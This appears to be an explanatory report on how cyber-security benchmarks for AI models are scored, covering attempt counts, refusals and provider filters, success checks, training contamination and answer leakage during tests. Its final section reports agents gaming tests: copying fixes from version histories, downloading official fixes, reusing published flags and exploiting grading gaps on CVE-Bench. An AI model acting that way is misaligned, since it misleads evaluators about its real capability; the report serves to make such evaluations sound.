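Anthropic argues that repeated trials better reflect a motivated attacker or defender, who can easily afford $45. This is a good argument when a sanitizer checks the results, because the operator can automatically discard 29 failures and keep the one success. A single trial is closer to the experience of a developer who asks once, or of a company that has to check thousands of programs on a fixed budget. A good report gives both the 30-trial score, often written "pass@30", and the single-trial score, "pass@1".

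More attempts don't always make up for a weaker model. On Cybench, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher with one attempt per task than the slightly older Claude Opus 4.1 did with ten.

"Attempt" also means very different amounts of work in different tests. An attempt in HonestCyberEval is a single input, while a trial in CyberGym is a whole session in which the agent can submit many inputs. Wang and colleagues found that agents typically submitted around ten. One CyberGym trial is therefore closer to two full rounds of the Nginx test than to one of its attempts, and 30 trials may involve hundreds of inputs.

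### Refusals and safeguards

All of this assumes that the model does not refuse the task and that its provider does not block it. Providers guard against misuse by training the model to refuse some requests and by running separate filters that block requests or answers. Some providers switch off the filters for approved security researchers.

Vals AI counts a refusal as a failure, which has a large effect on its ranking. The ordinary version of Claude Opus 5.5 scored 55% and ranked 40th out of 48 entries. A second entry for the same model, marked "CVP", scored 75% and ranked ninth. The letters apparently stand for Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, which lifts the filters for approved users. If so, the 19-point difference is due to restrictions on how the model can be used and by whom.

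Refusals may also explain some odd results elsewhere in the ranking. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol scored 78% and spent twelve minutes on the average task, while its successor, GPT-6.1 Sol, scored 39% and spent less than four. A model that refuses or is cut off by a filter would have short runs and low scores, but so would one that gives up easily. Checking the number of refusals would help distinguish these explanations before concluding that the newer model is less capable.

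Providers' filters can reduce the score to zero when the task looks more like an attack. In *ExploitGym*, Wang, Schiller and colleagues (2026) gave agents an input that already triggers a vulnerability and asked them to turn it into a working attack. GPT-5.5 succeeded on 120 of 898 tasks in the main experiments, which ran with the providers' filters off, and on none with OpenAI's default filters on. The filters blocked 88% of the runs before the agent had used any tools, and in the rest the agent never got beyond exploring the target.

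A model can still refuse with the filters off, because switching them off does not undo its training. In the main experiments, GPT-5.4 refused 36 times and GLM-5.1, a Chinese model, refused 23 times. A score without filters is therefore a lower bound on what the model could do if it always cooperated.

A government that wants to know what a stolen or openly released model could do should look at results without filters, while a company choosing a model to check its own code should look at results obtained with the same access it will have.

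A model that classifies a task as a likely test may also behave differently than it would in ordinary use. Testers may find this harder to notice in future. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

### What a fair report must state

A fair report gives readers enough detail to tell whether two scores are comparable. A report of the best result in the Nginx test might read as follows. The September 2024 version of o1-preview triggered 13 of 14 planted vulnerabilities. It received the harness, the faulty files and the name of the expected sanitizer report, but could not search the rest of the code or run commands. It had up to three rounds of five attempts, with feedback within each round, and one success in any round was enough. Refusals counted as failures.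 The full run cost about $106.

A reader can assemble all of this from the paper by Ristea and Mavroudis. The current version does not say how many vulnerabilities o1-preview solved on its first attempt, how many attempts it made in total or how often it refused. The first-attempt figure would be the most useful, because it would allow a comparison with tests that permit fewer attempts. The report should also state the reasoning setting if the model has an adjustable one, and for an agent, the scaffold and the limits on steps, time and money. It should also say if the provider switched off any filters.

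When testers change the conditions, they should either rerun the old models or warn readers against comparing old and new scores. After Vals AI changed the environment and grading software for CyberBench, it reran the models, published the results under a new version number and stated that they were not directly comparable with the earlier ones.

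## How is a success checked?

Two tests that give a model the same code, tools and attempts can still produce different scores if they count different inputs as successes. A check can produce false positives, inputs that pass without triggering the intended vulnerability, and false negatives, inputs that trigger it but fail the check.

### Two rules applied to one program

Ristea and Mavroudis look for the expected AddressSanitizer (ASan) message, with the other 13 planted vulnerabilities patched. Wang and colleagues accept any kind of sanitizer fault that occurs in the version before the official fix but not in the version after it.

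The two rules can give different results for an extended version of the greeting program that also prints the user's town. It copies the town into a second ten-byte space with the same missing check. The testers know only about the flaw in how the program copies the name, and the official fix shortens long names but doesn't change how the program handles towns.

| Input | Flaw triggered first | Expected-message rule | Before-and-after rule |
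|---|---|---|---|
| Long name | Name | Pass | Pass |
| Long town | Town | Pass (false positive) | Fail |
| Long name and long town | Name | Pass | Fail (false negative) |

The long town passes the first rule because it produces the same kind of report as the long name, but it fails the second because it also crashes the fixed program.

The second rule wrongly fails the third input. ASan stops the vulnerable program at the name, as the testers intended, but the fixed program gets past the name and then crashes on the town. The rule would also wrongly pass an input with only the long town if the developers had repaired both mistakes between the two versions.

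In the Nginx test, a false positive of this kind requires an unknown flaw or a patch that doesn't fully work. Such cases are probably rare, because the competition's entries had already searched the same code and the only unplanted bug DARPA reported from the semifinal was in SQLite3. Ristea and Mavroudis could have reduced the risk further by rerunning each successful input with the fourteenth patch applied, but they do not mention doing this.

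The rule can also reject a correct input, because the same bug can produce different reports. For one of the 14 vulnerabilities, a write past the end of a buffer, the expected report is a SEGV. An input that overran the buffer by less might produce an overflow report instead, and the software would count that input as a failure.

### What CyberGym's fixed versions exposed

During CyberGym's evaluation, agents wrote 759 inputs, across 60 projects, that crashed the fixed version of the program. Wang and colleagues ran these inputs on the latest version of each program, and 35 still caused a crash. After analysing the causes by hand and removing duplicates, they found nine previously unknown vulnerabilities, which had been in the software for at least 969 days on average.

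Other crashes came from the original flaw, which the developers had not fully repaired. To find these, the researchers compared the crash reports from agents' inputs on the fixed version with the original report, then inspected the closest matches. They identified 18 incomplete fixes in 15 projects. In GDAL, a library for geographic data, the developers needed three changes to repair one null pointer dereference, and agents could still trigger it at the same place after the first change.

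The paper's introduction instead gives ten previously unknown vulnerabilities and 17 incomplete fixes. The figures of nine and 18 come from the body of the paper and agree with the totals in its abstract, which include 25 more vulnerabilities from a separate open-ended search.

If a fix is incomplete, a correct input can crash both the flawed and the fixed version and so score zero. Agents happened to reveal 18 such cases, and in each one Wang and colleagues replaced the fixed version with the first version that fully removed the flaw. Any incomplete fixes that no agent revealed remained uncorrected.

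### How often CyberGym's rule is wrong

Ding and Wu (2026), in *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation*, looked for problems in all 1,507 CyberGym tasks. They had a language model compare each task's materials twice, and human experts settled the cases where the two results differed. They labelled 338 tasks (22.4%) inconsistent. In 205 of these, the fixed version still contains a flaw that fits the task's description. In another 110, the description and the official fix both concern a different flaw from the one the known input triggers.

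They then examined a full run by GLM-5.3, which passed CyberGym's rule on 1,286 tasks. According to their analysis, 89 of the passing inputs triggered a different flaw, and another 10 produced no usable sanitizer report. Excluding these 99 passes lowers the model's score from 85.3% to 78.8%.

One of the 89 involved HarfBuzz, a library that arranges text for display. The intended flaw was in code that reads one kind of font table. GLM-5.3's input had no such table and instead crashed the code for a different font format. The input passed because the developers had also fixed that code between the two versions.

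Errors in the other direction were less common. GLM-5.3's final input crashed both versions in 149 tasks, and in 20 of these it appeared to trigger the right flaw in the vulnerable version. Counting every input that triggered the right flaw, whatever happened in the fixed version, gives a score of 80.1%, so CyberGym's rule overstated the model's success in this run by about five percentage points. Better task materials would not remove all of this error, because 39 of the 89 wrong-flaw passes came from tasks in which Ding and Wu had found no inconsistency.

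These corrections are uncertain. For 782 inputs, software counted the flaw as the right one because the kind of error and the first three relevant functions in the report matched. A language model judged nearly all the rest. Independent reviewers did not check either set of verdicts, so nobody knows how many of the 89 are mistakes.

### Which flaw should count?

Triggering a different flaw is an error only if the test asks for a particular one. As Ding and Wu acknowledge, an agent in CyberGym's main task sees a description of the flaw but not the original crash report. An input that triggers another flaw fitting that description is therefore a reasonable answer.

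In CyberGym-E2E, an agent has to find, trigger and repair a vulnerability without a description of it. Shi and colleagues count any flaw towards the main score, and GPT-5.4 succeeded in 65.9% of the tasks. In only 22.2% of the tasks did its repair also stop the known triggering input from causing a crash, which suggests that it had found the intended flaw. The higher figure matters more to a developer looking for any flaws in a program, while the lower one is a better guide to whether the model would find a specific flaw that an attacker already knows about.

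It can also be unclear whether two faults come from one flaw or two. Ding and Wu generally treat two copies of the same faulty code in a program as one flaw, but the organisers of the AIxCC final counted five overflows in one function as five vulnerabilities. Testers should state which convention they use, because the choice affects the number of tasks and the number of successes.

### Correct inputs that a check can miss

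In the final, held in August 2025, seven automated systems searched C and Java projects for 63 vulnerabilities, most of them planted. Each system had to decide which of its own inputs to submit, and *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) reports several ways these decisions went wrong.

One flaw in systemd, software that manages services on Linux computers, causes a crash only on the second run. The organisers ran each input 100 times by default. Systems that ran an input only once got no crash, so they discarded a valid answer.

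Another flaw, in the video decoder dav1d, was a signed integer overflow, which occurs when the result of a calculation is too large for its number type. ASan does not detect this error, but another tool, UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer, does. Several teams had included that sanitizer, but only the system from the security company Trail of Bits handled the vulnerability correctly.

The choice of sanitizer matters for CyberGym too. In 287 of its tasks, the fault is that the program uses a value it never set. ASan is not designed to detect this, so a tester who rebuilt every program with ASan alone could reject many correct inputs.

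The five overflows were in shadowsocks-libev, a program that relays internet traffic. Their reports differed only by line number, so systems that grouped reports by function or by general similarity treated four of the five as duplicates. Four flaws in the Java library PDFBox caused a similar problem. They all made the program run until it hit a time limit, which produced nearly identical reports.

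Removing duplicates is still necessary. One finalist's system produced more than 1,200 inputs for a single vulnerability, and counting each as a discovery would have made its result meaningless. Grouping by line number would have separated the five overflows, but it can also count one flaw several times if it causes crashes in different places. Counting distinct vulnerabilities therefore requires someone to trace the reports back to their causes.

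### Flaws that sanitizers do not detect

The sanitizers in these tests check for violations of rules that apply to C programs in general, such as writing past the end of a buffer. They don't check whether a particular program does what it is supposed to do. If the greeting program gave every customer an administrator's discount, ASan would report nothing, because the program would be using its memory correctly.

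ASan also reports nothing when a program writes passwords to a public log file or encrypts its customer list with an easily guessed key. It can detect a leaked secret only when the leak involves an invalid memory access, such as reading past the end of a buffer.

Wang and colleagues list logic flaws and cryptographic weaknesses among the vulnerability types that CyberGym doesn't cover. Shi and colleagues add injection, in which a program wrongly treats part of its input as a command. They say their framework could use any other automated check. Someone would first have to define a violation, which for a logic error usually means writing a separate rule for each program.

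Checks that a model writes for itself can be unreliable. *From Runnable to Verifiable* (2026) examined 30 scripts, written by LLM-driven systems, that were supposed to trigger a vulnerability and report whether they had succeeded. Of these, 17 reported success, but 11 of those gave the same signal on the patched software. Four of the ten scripts that did succeed failed to report it. Some scripts "simulated" the vulnerability by forcing a crash themselves, which would work on any version of the software. The sample is small, but an error rate this high is a good reason not to let the model score its own attempts.

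### Checks that a test should publish

The testers should first show that the known triggering input causes the fault in the vulnerable version and no fault in the fixed version. Wang and colleagues did this for every CyberGym task. This check confirms that the task is possible and that the official fix works for at least one input, though other inputs may still cause the fault.

The scoring software also needs to be tested. The Inspect version of Wang and colleagues' test had a bug that made it check the wrong input. (Inspect is the framework that Ristea and Mavroudis also used.) Its maintainers fixed the bug in April 2026 and declared all results from earlier versions invalid. Testers can catch many such bugs by submitting, exactly as a model would, one input that should pass and one that should fail. The Inspect version also lists inputs that crash the patched program separately from the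 failures, because they may be new discoveries.

Testers should also run each input a model produces several times on both versions, because some faults appear only intermittently. *SEC-bench Pro* (2026), a test that covers browser engines and the Linux kernel, does this with its known inputs and keeps a task only if the fix blocks the fault every time.

Suppose an input triggers an unrelated flaw that the official fix leaves in place, and that this flaw causes a crash with probability *p* on each run, independently of the others. The testers run the input *n* times on each version. They accept it if the vulnerable version crashes at least once and the fixed version never does. The probability of a false positive is then

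$$\left(1-(1-p)^n\right)(1-p)^n.$$

If the flaw causes a crash in half of all runs, a single run on each version gives a false positive 25% of the time, and ten runs on each reduce this to about 0.1%. For a rarer flaw, a few repetitions can increase the false positive rate. If the flaw causes a crash in one run in ten, the rate is 9% with a single run and 23% with ten, because the extra runs make it more likely that the vulnerable version will crash at least once. With 100 runs, the rate is close to zero. Testers therefore have to base the number of runs on the rarest flaw they want to handle correctly.

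Finally, a person should read a sample of the successes. *PoC-Gym* (2026) manually reviewed the inputs that passed its first automatic check but, according to a second, never reached the vulnerable code. Reading these suspicious cases is an efficient way to find out why a check fails. It can't reveal false positives that pass both checks, so testers also need to read a random sample of all the successes.

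If reviewers read *n* randomly chosen successes and find no false positives, they can be about 95% confident that the true share of false positives among all successes is below 3/*n*. After reading 40, they could rule out only rates above 7.5%, and they would need to read about 300 to rule out rates above 1%. In the Nginx test, reviewers could read every success, since even the best model produced only 13.

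## How can one tell that a model was not trained on the answer?

Even a perfect check can't show how a model came up with its input. The model may have repeated a solution it read during training. This problem, called training contamination, arises when a test's tasks or answers are in the model's training data.

A model can benefit from its training data even if that data did not include the input that triggers the crash. For example, if it learned the developers' fix during training, it has some of the help that CyberGym provides only at level 3, even when the tester shows it only the source code.

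Developers rarely disclose what they train their models on, so testers mostly have to rely on indirect evidence.

### What the dates prove for the Nginx test

One common control is to use only tasks that appeared after the model's training cutoff. The stated cutoff usually refers to the text used in the first stage of training. Developers then refine the model with worked examples and problems whose answers software can check, and some of that material may be newer. The date of the finished version is a firmer limit, because the model can't have trained on anything that appeared later.

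Ristea and Mavroudis write that their models "could not have been pre-trained on this data", and elsewhere call it "highly unlikely" that the Nginx project was in the training data. They say that the answers were released after the semifinal but give no exact date. DARPA announced the semifinal results on 11 August 2024, and the first version of the paper appeared that October, so the organisers must have published the answers between those dates.

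The table compares this period with the date in each version's name and the stated cutoff. The cutoffs come from OpenAI's and Anthropic's documentation, except for Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, which comes from Zhang and colleagues.

| Model | Version date | Stated cutoff | Could it have trained on the answers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (two versions) | 13 May and 6 August 2024 | October 2023 | No |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June) | 20 June 2024 | April 2024 | No |
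| o1-preview, o1-mini | 12 September 2024 | October 2023 | Very unlikely |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October) | 22 October 2024 | April 2024 | Unlikely |
| o1 | 17 December 2024 | October 2023 | Unlikely |
| o3-mini | 31 January 2025 | October 2023 | Unlikely |
| GPT-4.5 | 27 February 2025 | October 2023 | Unlikely |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19 February 2025 | October 2024 | Possibly |

Only the models in the first two rows "could not" have been trained on the answers. We can be almost as sure about o1-preview, which had the best result, because its version date is just a month after the semifinal. OpenAI would have had to collect the answers and train a nearly finished model on them within that month. The models marked "unlikely" could have been trained on the answers only in a later stage, after their stated cutoffs.

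The dates don't show whether Claude 3.7 Sonnet was trained on the answers, because its training cutoff may be as much as eleven weeks after they became public. Zhang and colleagues call this model contamination-free, but they ran it on vulnerabilities from the 2025 final, which came well after its cutoff.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet triggered ten vulnerabilities, three more than its predecessor. Training on the answers could explain the improvement, but so could a better model with a reasoning budget. It failed on the vulnerability that needs a very long input because its inputs were far too short. A model that had memorised the organisers' solution would presumably have produced an input of roughly the right length. Models also recall text much better when it occurs many times in their training data, and a project that had been online for a few weeks would have had few copies. Contamination therefore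 probably contributed little to this score, although the dates can't rule it out.

The table omits Google's two Gemini models, whose version names contain no date. One triggered only four of the 14 vulnerabilities and the other only five, so memorised answers can't have helped them much.

### Two years after the release

For models released in 2026, dates can no longer rule out training on the answers, because the organisers' answers have been online since 2024. Ristea and Mavroudis's paper also shows working inputs for two of the vulnerabilities, slightly shortened, and their test code has been public since February 2025. A developer who collects public code and papers for training could easily include any of this without meaning to.

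*Direction for Detection* predicted this problem for the whole competition. The survey warns that the challenges DARPA releases may enter the training data of later models and reintroduce the leakage that the competition's structure was meant to avoid. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* scheduled the release of the final's challenges for October 2025, after the software's maintainers had learned of the flaws. The AI Cyber Challenge's *Open Source Archive* now invites the public to use the competition's challenges and the finalists' systems. Releasing the challenges helps people who build security tools, but makes the challenges less suitable for testing later models.

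A particular 2026 model may not have learned the Nginx answers, either because its developer filtered them out or because the model didn't retain them. But if the model scores 14 out of 14, a tester can't tell whether it worked out the answers or recalled them. Ristea and Mavroudis acknowledge this risk and propose adding tasks from outside the competition.

### CyberGym's before-and-after comparison

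A large test can also compare a model's results on vulnerabilities that became public before and after its cutoff. If the model does better on the earlier ones, memory may be helping it. Wang and colleagues made this comparison with CyberGym, whose vulnerabilities became public between January 2017 and April 2025. They included the four models that had more than 50 tasks after their cutoffs.

The first two columns of figures below are theirs. The last two are calculated from their counts. A positive difference means that the model did better on the older tasks.

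| Model | Before cutoff | After cutoff | Difference (points) | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.9% (169 of 1,419) | 12.5% (11 of 88) | −0.6 | −8 to 7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 9.7% (133 of 1,365) | 5.6% (8 of 142) | 4.1 | 0 to 8 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 7.7% (108 of 1,394) | 8.0% (9 of 113) | −0.2 | −5 to 5 |
| o4-mini | 2.4% (33 of 1,365) | 2.8% (4 of 142) | −0.4 | −3 to 2 |

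Wang and colleagues applied two standard statistical tests to each pair of rates. Each test gives a p-value, the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if the model's true success rate were the same in both groups. The p-values were 0.13 and 0.11 for GPT-4.1, and 0.77 or higher for the other three models. The researchers conclude that contamination had a limited effect.

For three of the models there is indeed no sign of an effect, since they did slightly better on the newer tasks. GPT-4.1 is the interesting case. With success rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ on $n_1$ older and $n_2$ newer tasks, an approximate 95% interval for the difference is

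$$p_1 - p_2 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n_1} + \frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n_2}}.$$

For GPT-4.1 this gives 4.1 ± 4.1 percentage points, or about 0 to 8. The interval barely reaches zero even though the p-value is 0.11, because the test assumes that both groups have the same true rate, which widens its margin of error. Both calculations are rough, since the smaller group has only eight successes. Newcombe's method, which is more accurate for small counts, gives an interval from about −1 to 7.

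These figures are compatible with both no contamination and a great deal of it. If GPT-4.1's true success rate on vulnerabilities it has never read about is 5.6%, it would have solved about 77 of the older tasks without help from memory. It actually solved 133, so memory would account for 56 of its successes, or 42%. The share would be even larger at the upper end of the interval.

The comparison would probably have missed an effect of this size. If GPT-4.1's true success rates were 9.7% before the cutoff and 5.6% after it, a comparison with 142 newer tasks would produce a p-value below 0.05 only about three times in ten. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference, Wang and colleagues would have needed about 450 newer tasks. The result also depended on very few tasks. If GPT-4.1 had succeeded on six tasks after the cutoff instead of eight, the second p-value would have been 0.03, and the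 paper might have reported evidence of contamination.

The older and newer tasks could also differ in difficulty, which might hide an effect of memory or look like one. To check this, Wang and colleagues compared the lengths of the known triggering inputs, since agents do worse on tasks with long ones, and found them similar in both groups. The check is sensible, but length is only a rough guide to difficulty.

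GPT-4.1's results without descriptions give some reason to doubt that contamination has a large effect. At level 0, it triggered 5 of the 142 newer vulnerabilities (3.5%), the same rate as for all 1,507 tasks. Memory might matter most at this level, because an agent that recalled the flaw would not have to search for it. But a description might also help the model recall the flaw, in which case contamination would show up more at level 1. Adding the description raised successes only from five to eight on the newer tasks, but nearly tripled them on the older ones. With so few successes on the newer tasks, this difference could easily be chance.

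Wang and colleagues also argue that a model can't simply retrieve the complex reasoning needed to trigger these vulnerabilities, because nobody has published it. This argument has some force, since a model that remembers a repair still has to build the input that triggers the crash. They add that the low scores of all the models they tested support their view. That support is gone now that scores have risen, with GLM-5.3 passing CyberGym's rule on 85% of the tasks in the run that Ding and Wu examined.

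If a model's training cutoff is later than April 2025, nobody can use the existing tasks to compare its results on vulnerabilities from before and after the cutoff, because every task would be in the "before" group. The test's makers would have to keep adding new vulnerabilities, with hundreds needed for each comparison.

### New flaws in remembered code

Testers can write their own vulnerabilities instead of waiting for new ones to appear. If they write them after the model has been trained, it can't have read about those flaws. This is a strong control as long as the flaws are new. *Direction for Detection* points out that some planted vulnerabilities may be old ones that organisers have put back, and that a model may have read the original reports.

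Accounts differ on whether the AIxCC final reused old vulnerabilities, which a model might have seen in training. Trail of Bits' *Buckle up, Buttercup, AIxCC's scored round is underway* (2025), published shortly before the results, said the vulnerabilities were often historical ones that the organisers had reinserted. Zhang and colleagues, who had access to the organisers' records, report that most were written by hand to avoid contamination, with historical flaws as inspiration. Their account is probably more reliable, since Trail of Bits was a competitor and had not yet been told what the challenges contained. A flaw inspired by an old one could still be easier for a model that has read about the original.

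At least one of the Nginx flaws can't be a simple copy of an old one. It depends on a web request option that isn't in the official web standard, so the organisers presumably wrote the feature along with the flaw. Most models failed to trigger it.

When the organisers plant a new flaw in a famous program such as Nginx by removing a check, the models have almost certainly been trained on the correct version of that code. A model could in principle detect where the file differs from that version and look for the flaw there. Language models learn by predicting the next piece of text, so they might pick up on an unexpected change to familiar code.

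If a model has memorized a program's original code, a flaw planted there later is easier to find, and the dates don't reveal this advantage. The flaw may be newer than the model's training cutoff, while the original code, which is equivalent to the repair, is years older. A natural vulnerability that became public after the cutoff was usually already in the program when the model was trained on it, so the memorized code contains the mistake too.

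This advantage would matter a lot in the Nginx test, where the model already has the right file and mainly needs to find the faulty passage and reach it. It would disappear on a company's private code. However, this is only an argument that a model could use remembered code this way. Familiarity with the program is evidently not enough by itself, since GPT-4o had surely read Nginx too, and each of its two versions triggered only five of the 14 vulnerabilities.

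A direct test would be to disguise Nginx's code by renaming its functions and variables and rewriting its files without changing what they do, then run the same models on the original and disguised versions. Ristea and Mavroudis do not report such an experiment.

### What happens when testers hide a program's name

The closest available evidence comes from a test of a different kind of flaw. *Discovery or Memorization?* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces AnonVul, a set of 132 vulnerabilities made public between January 2025 and March 2026. These are business-logic flaws, in which an application breaks its own rules about who may do what. For example, an ordinary user may be able to create an access token with an administrator's powers.

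The researchers disguised each application by removing product names, version numbers and the identifiers of public security reports, and by changing details that could together identify the software, such as its web addresses and port numbers. They kept roles, permissions and the order of operations, because an agent needs these to understand the application. After each change, they reran a known attack to confirm that it still worked on the flawed version and that the repaired version still blocked it.

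They then took 20 of the vulnerabilities and restored the names. With and without the names, six agents tried each vulnerability twice, once with access only to the running application and once with its source code as well, for 240 attempts per condition. The agents succeeded in 51 attempts (21.25%) with the names disguised and 98 (40.83%) with them visible. In 31.3% of the attempts with names visible, the agent referred to specific prior knowledge of the software.

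A gain this large is unlikely to be luck, and it shows that recognising a program can help an agent a great deal. But the agents may not have memorised the flaws, because a program's name also lets them recall ordinary knowledge, such as how the application organises its accounts and which requests it accepts. A human expert or an attacker would use the same knowledge.

One of Yang and colleagues' examples, a flaw in Graylog, illustrates the difference. Companies use Graylog to collect and search their computers' activity records. An agent running Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the flaw after noting that it was considering known Graylog vulnerabilities. The identifier it wrote ended in "XXXX" instead of a number, and its description said only that there might be ways around the permission checks. This looks more like a good guess about where Graylog tends to have flaws than a memory of a particular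 report. Three other models also tried to recall Graylog flaws but did not find this one.

The result may not fully apply to the Nginx test. AnonVul's 20 vulnerabilities were somewhat easier for the agents than the whole set, and its applications use several programming languages. Its vulnerabilities also depend on rules specific to each application, so knowing the application is especially useful. To trigger a memory error in C, a model has to work out sizes and addresses from code it can read whether or not it already knows the application. On the other hand, the Nginx models received real, undisguised Nginx files, and Nginx is far better known than most of the software in AnonVul. The finding makes the remembered-code argument more plausible but doesn't show how many of o1-preview's 13 successes depended on remembered code.

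CyberGym compares tasks from before and after the training cutoff, but both groups come from the same collection of widely used projects, so a model may know the software equally well in both. The comparison can therefore show whether it helps to have read about a flaw, but not how much it helps to have read the program.

### Testing what a model remembers

Testers can also look for signs of memory by asking the model whether it knows the test, though this is the crudest method. In *Exploring the Potential and Limitations of Large Language Models for Novice Program* (2025), GPT-3.5-Turbo said it knew Codeflaws, a collection of faulty programs, and described programs with intentional security vulnerabilities. Codeflaws contains ordinary mistakes from programming contests, so the model had apparently guessed from the name. Yet when the researchers asked about a particular contest problem by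 number, it gave the right title and a correct summary. Correct, specific details are therefore better evidence of memory than a model's claim to know a test, which is weak evidence.

A better way to test recall is to ask the model for something it could hardly guess and compare its answer with the original. *Methods to Assess the UK Government's Current Role as a Data Provider* (2024) describes such an experiment, in which researchers asked GPT models for email addresses from the Enron collection, a public archive of a bankrupt company's messages. They already knew that the archive was in the training data, so they could see how well the prompts retrieved its contents.

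The tester could give the model the first half of a triggering input and ask it to continue. CyberGym's known inputs would suit this test well, because a fuzzer produced them and many contain long runs of bytes with no obvious pattern. If the model continued the input exactly for a hundred such bytes, that would be very strong evidence of memorisation. The organisers' inputs for Nginx would be a weaker test, since much of a web request is standard and a model could fill it in without having read the original. The tester could instead ask for the organisers' explanation of the flaw, but a capable model might work that out from the code.

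A failed recall test proves much less than a successful one. The prompt may not have brought out the memory, or the model may have retained the idea of the solution but not its wording. Its developer may also have trained it not to repeat long passages of text.

Test makers can prepare for recall tests by putting a marker string, often called a canary, in every file of the test. The marker is a long random sequence of characters, so developers can search their training data for it and remove any file that contains it. If a model can later complete the string from its first few characters, it was almost certainly trained on a file that contained it. That doesn't prove the model was trained on the solutions, because the file might have been a discussion of the test with no answers in it. If the model can't complete the string, the result is even harder to interpret, because someone may have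 copied the answers to a page without the marker, or a developer may have deleted the marker and kept the rest. Markers also have to be in place from the start, since adding one to the Nginx project today wouldn't mark the copies people have already made.

The most direct method is to search the training data. *LessLeak-Bench* (2025), a study of 83 software engineering tests, searched the published training data of open models. For models such as ChatGPT, whose data is secret, it suggests searching the largest open collection of training text. If a test's answers turn up there, other developers may well have collected them too, but a search that finds nothing doesn't rule out that a company found them elsewhere. The researchers chose open models because they knew of no highly effective automatic tool for finding leaks without access to the training data.

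### Keeping the answers private

A test maker can also keep tasks private. The *Theoretical Physics Benchmark*, a set of physics problems for language models, keeps about 50 problems private. Its makers published 10 others with solutions to show what the test involves, and they expect those to end up in training data.

It is hard to keep test tasks private because the tester has to show them to the model. According to *Theoretical Physics Benchmark (TPBench)* (2025), OpenAI trained on conversations from its chat website but not on requests sent through its programming interface (API). The researchers generally used the API. They had run some problems through the website early in the project, but took care never to enter the expert solutions there.

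Even if a tester withholds the solution to a crash test, it can still end up in training data. When a model succeeds, its transcript contains the faulty code, a working input and a sanitizer report confirming the crash. This is excellent training material, and the model's provider may hold a copy. Unless the model runs on the tester's own computers, a tester who sends it private vulnerabilities depends on the provider's promise not to train on them.

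Some test makers publish the tasks but hide the final answer. Inspect Evals' *GDM Dangerous Capabilities*, a public version of Google DeepMind's hacking challenges, hides its "flags", the secret strings that an agent has to find to prove that it succeeded. In the public setup files, placeholders replace the real flags so that web scrapers don't collect them. This prevents a model from learning the flags, but the model can still learn the steps that lead to them if someone publishes those steps. The method is even less useful for crash tests, where the solution is the input itself and many different inputs can trigger the same flaw.

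One drawback of private tests is that outsiders can't inspect them. Ding and Wu could find hundreds of inconsistent tasks in CyberGym only because its makers had published the material. If CyberGym had been private, those errors would probably have continued to affect its scores.

Publishing the tasks only after the test gives most of the benefits of both secrecy and openness. The AIxCC organisers wrote new vulnerabilities, ran all the finalists' systems on them and released the challenges afterwards. The systems could not have trained on the answers, and other researchers can now check the tasks. The same approach would work for language models if the testers ran every model they wanted to compare before the release. To add a model a year later, they would need a new set of vulnerabilities, and they would have to run some of the older models on the new set too, to find out whether the two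 sets were equally hard.

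## How can the answer leak in while the test is running?

If testers write new vulnerabilities after a model is finished, its training data can't contain the answers, but the model may still get access to them during the test. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman (2025) call this "solution contamination". They wrote for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that tests AI models.

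CAISI defines solution contamination as an agent solving a task with information that the testers did not mean to provide and that would not be available in the real situation the test imitates. Looking up the Nginx manual doesn't count, because any security researcher would do that, but downloading the official fix does, because no fix would be available for a flaw that nobody has fixed yet.

CAISI's *Background* argues that the score misleads people whether or not the model understood that it was breaking a rule, and that comparisons become unfair to models that keep to the intent of the task.

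### Where agents find answers

Programmers record every change to a project in a version history, usually with a system called Git. If a test uses a bug that developers have already fixed and the agent receives the full history, that history also contains the fix. This affected SWE-bench, a family of tests in which agents repair real bugs in open-source software. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the coding model IQuest-Coder-V1 copied roughly a quarter of its correct SWE-bench answers from the history.

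An agent can also find the answer on the internet. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) describes a run in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to repair a flaw in a compression library. After reading the description, the agent made four web requests in a row, and the last one fetched the official fix. Switching off its web search tool would not have prevented this, because an agent that can run commands can also use them to download pages. CAISI found that GPT-5 and o3 had sometimes copied the secret string in Cybench tasks from solutions people posted after the original hacking competitions.

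Test makers also leave answers in the test environment by accident. CAISI discovered that agents had found a Cybench solution in a configuration file. In early runs of *DistDebug-Bench* (2026), which tests how well agents diagnose faults in distributed systems, folder names contained the original bug report's number, which agents could use to search for the fix. In an earlier version of *DoGBench* (2026), a test of writing software documentation, agents in 6% of runs copied other agents' earlier work because the agents shared a machine.

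Finally, an agent may be able to pass without the answer if the grading has a gap. CAISI calls this "grader gaming" and found it on its internal version of CVE-Bench, a test of attacks on web applications. Some tasks required the agent to make a server unresponsive by using a particular vulnerability, but agents overwhelmed the server with data instead. At least 4.8% of CAISI's runs on this test succeeded in ways like this. Overloading the program would not work in an AddressSanitizer (ASan) test, because it doesn't produce a memory error report.

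Version 2.0 of CVE-Bench closed two other gaps. In three tasks, the agent had to make a web application contact a forbidden server, but the scoring software checked only that something had contacted it, so agents passed by contacting it themselves. In nine others, the software gave credit if a certain database command appeared in the logs, even if the database had never executed it. Zhu, Kellermann and Kang report in *CVE-Bench v2.0* that success rates fell by up to 10% after the first repair and up to 32.5% after the second. The new version also generates its secret strings when the test starts, so a previously published string is useless.

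### What the Nginx test rules out

HonestCyberEval avoids most of these leaks because the model can only read the text it is given and submit inputs. It also has no network connection, as long as the testers keep any web search built into the provider's service off. Nginx's rewritten version history adds protection only if someone gives a model the repository.

A small loophole in the grading could let a model pass without causing a crash. The model knows which sanitizer report the grading software checks for, so if the harness ever printed part of an input, an input containing the report's name could pass. Ristea and Mavroudis report no such case, and a tester could prevent it by having ASan write its report to a separate file.

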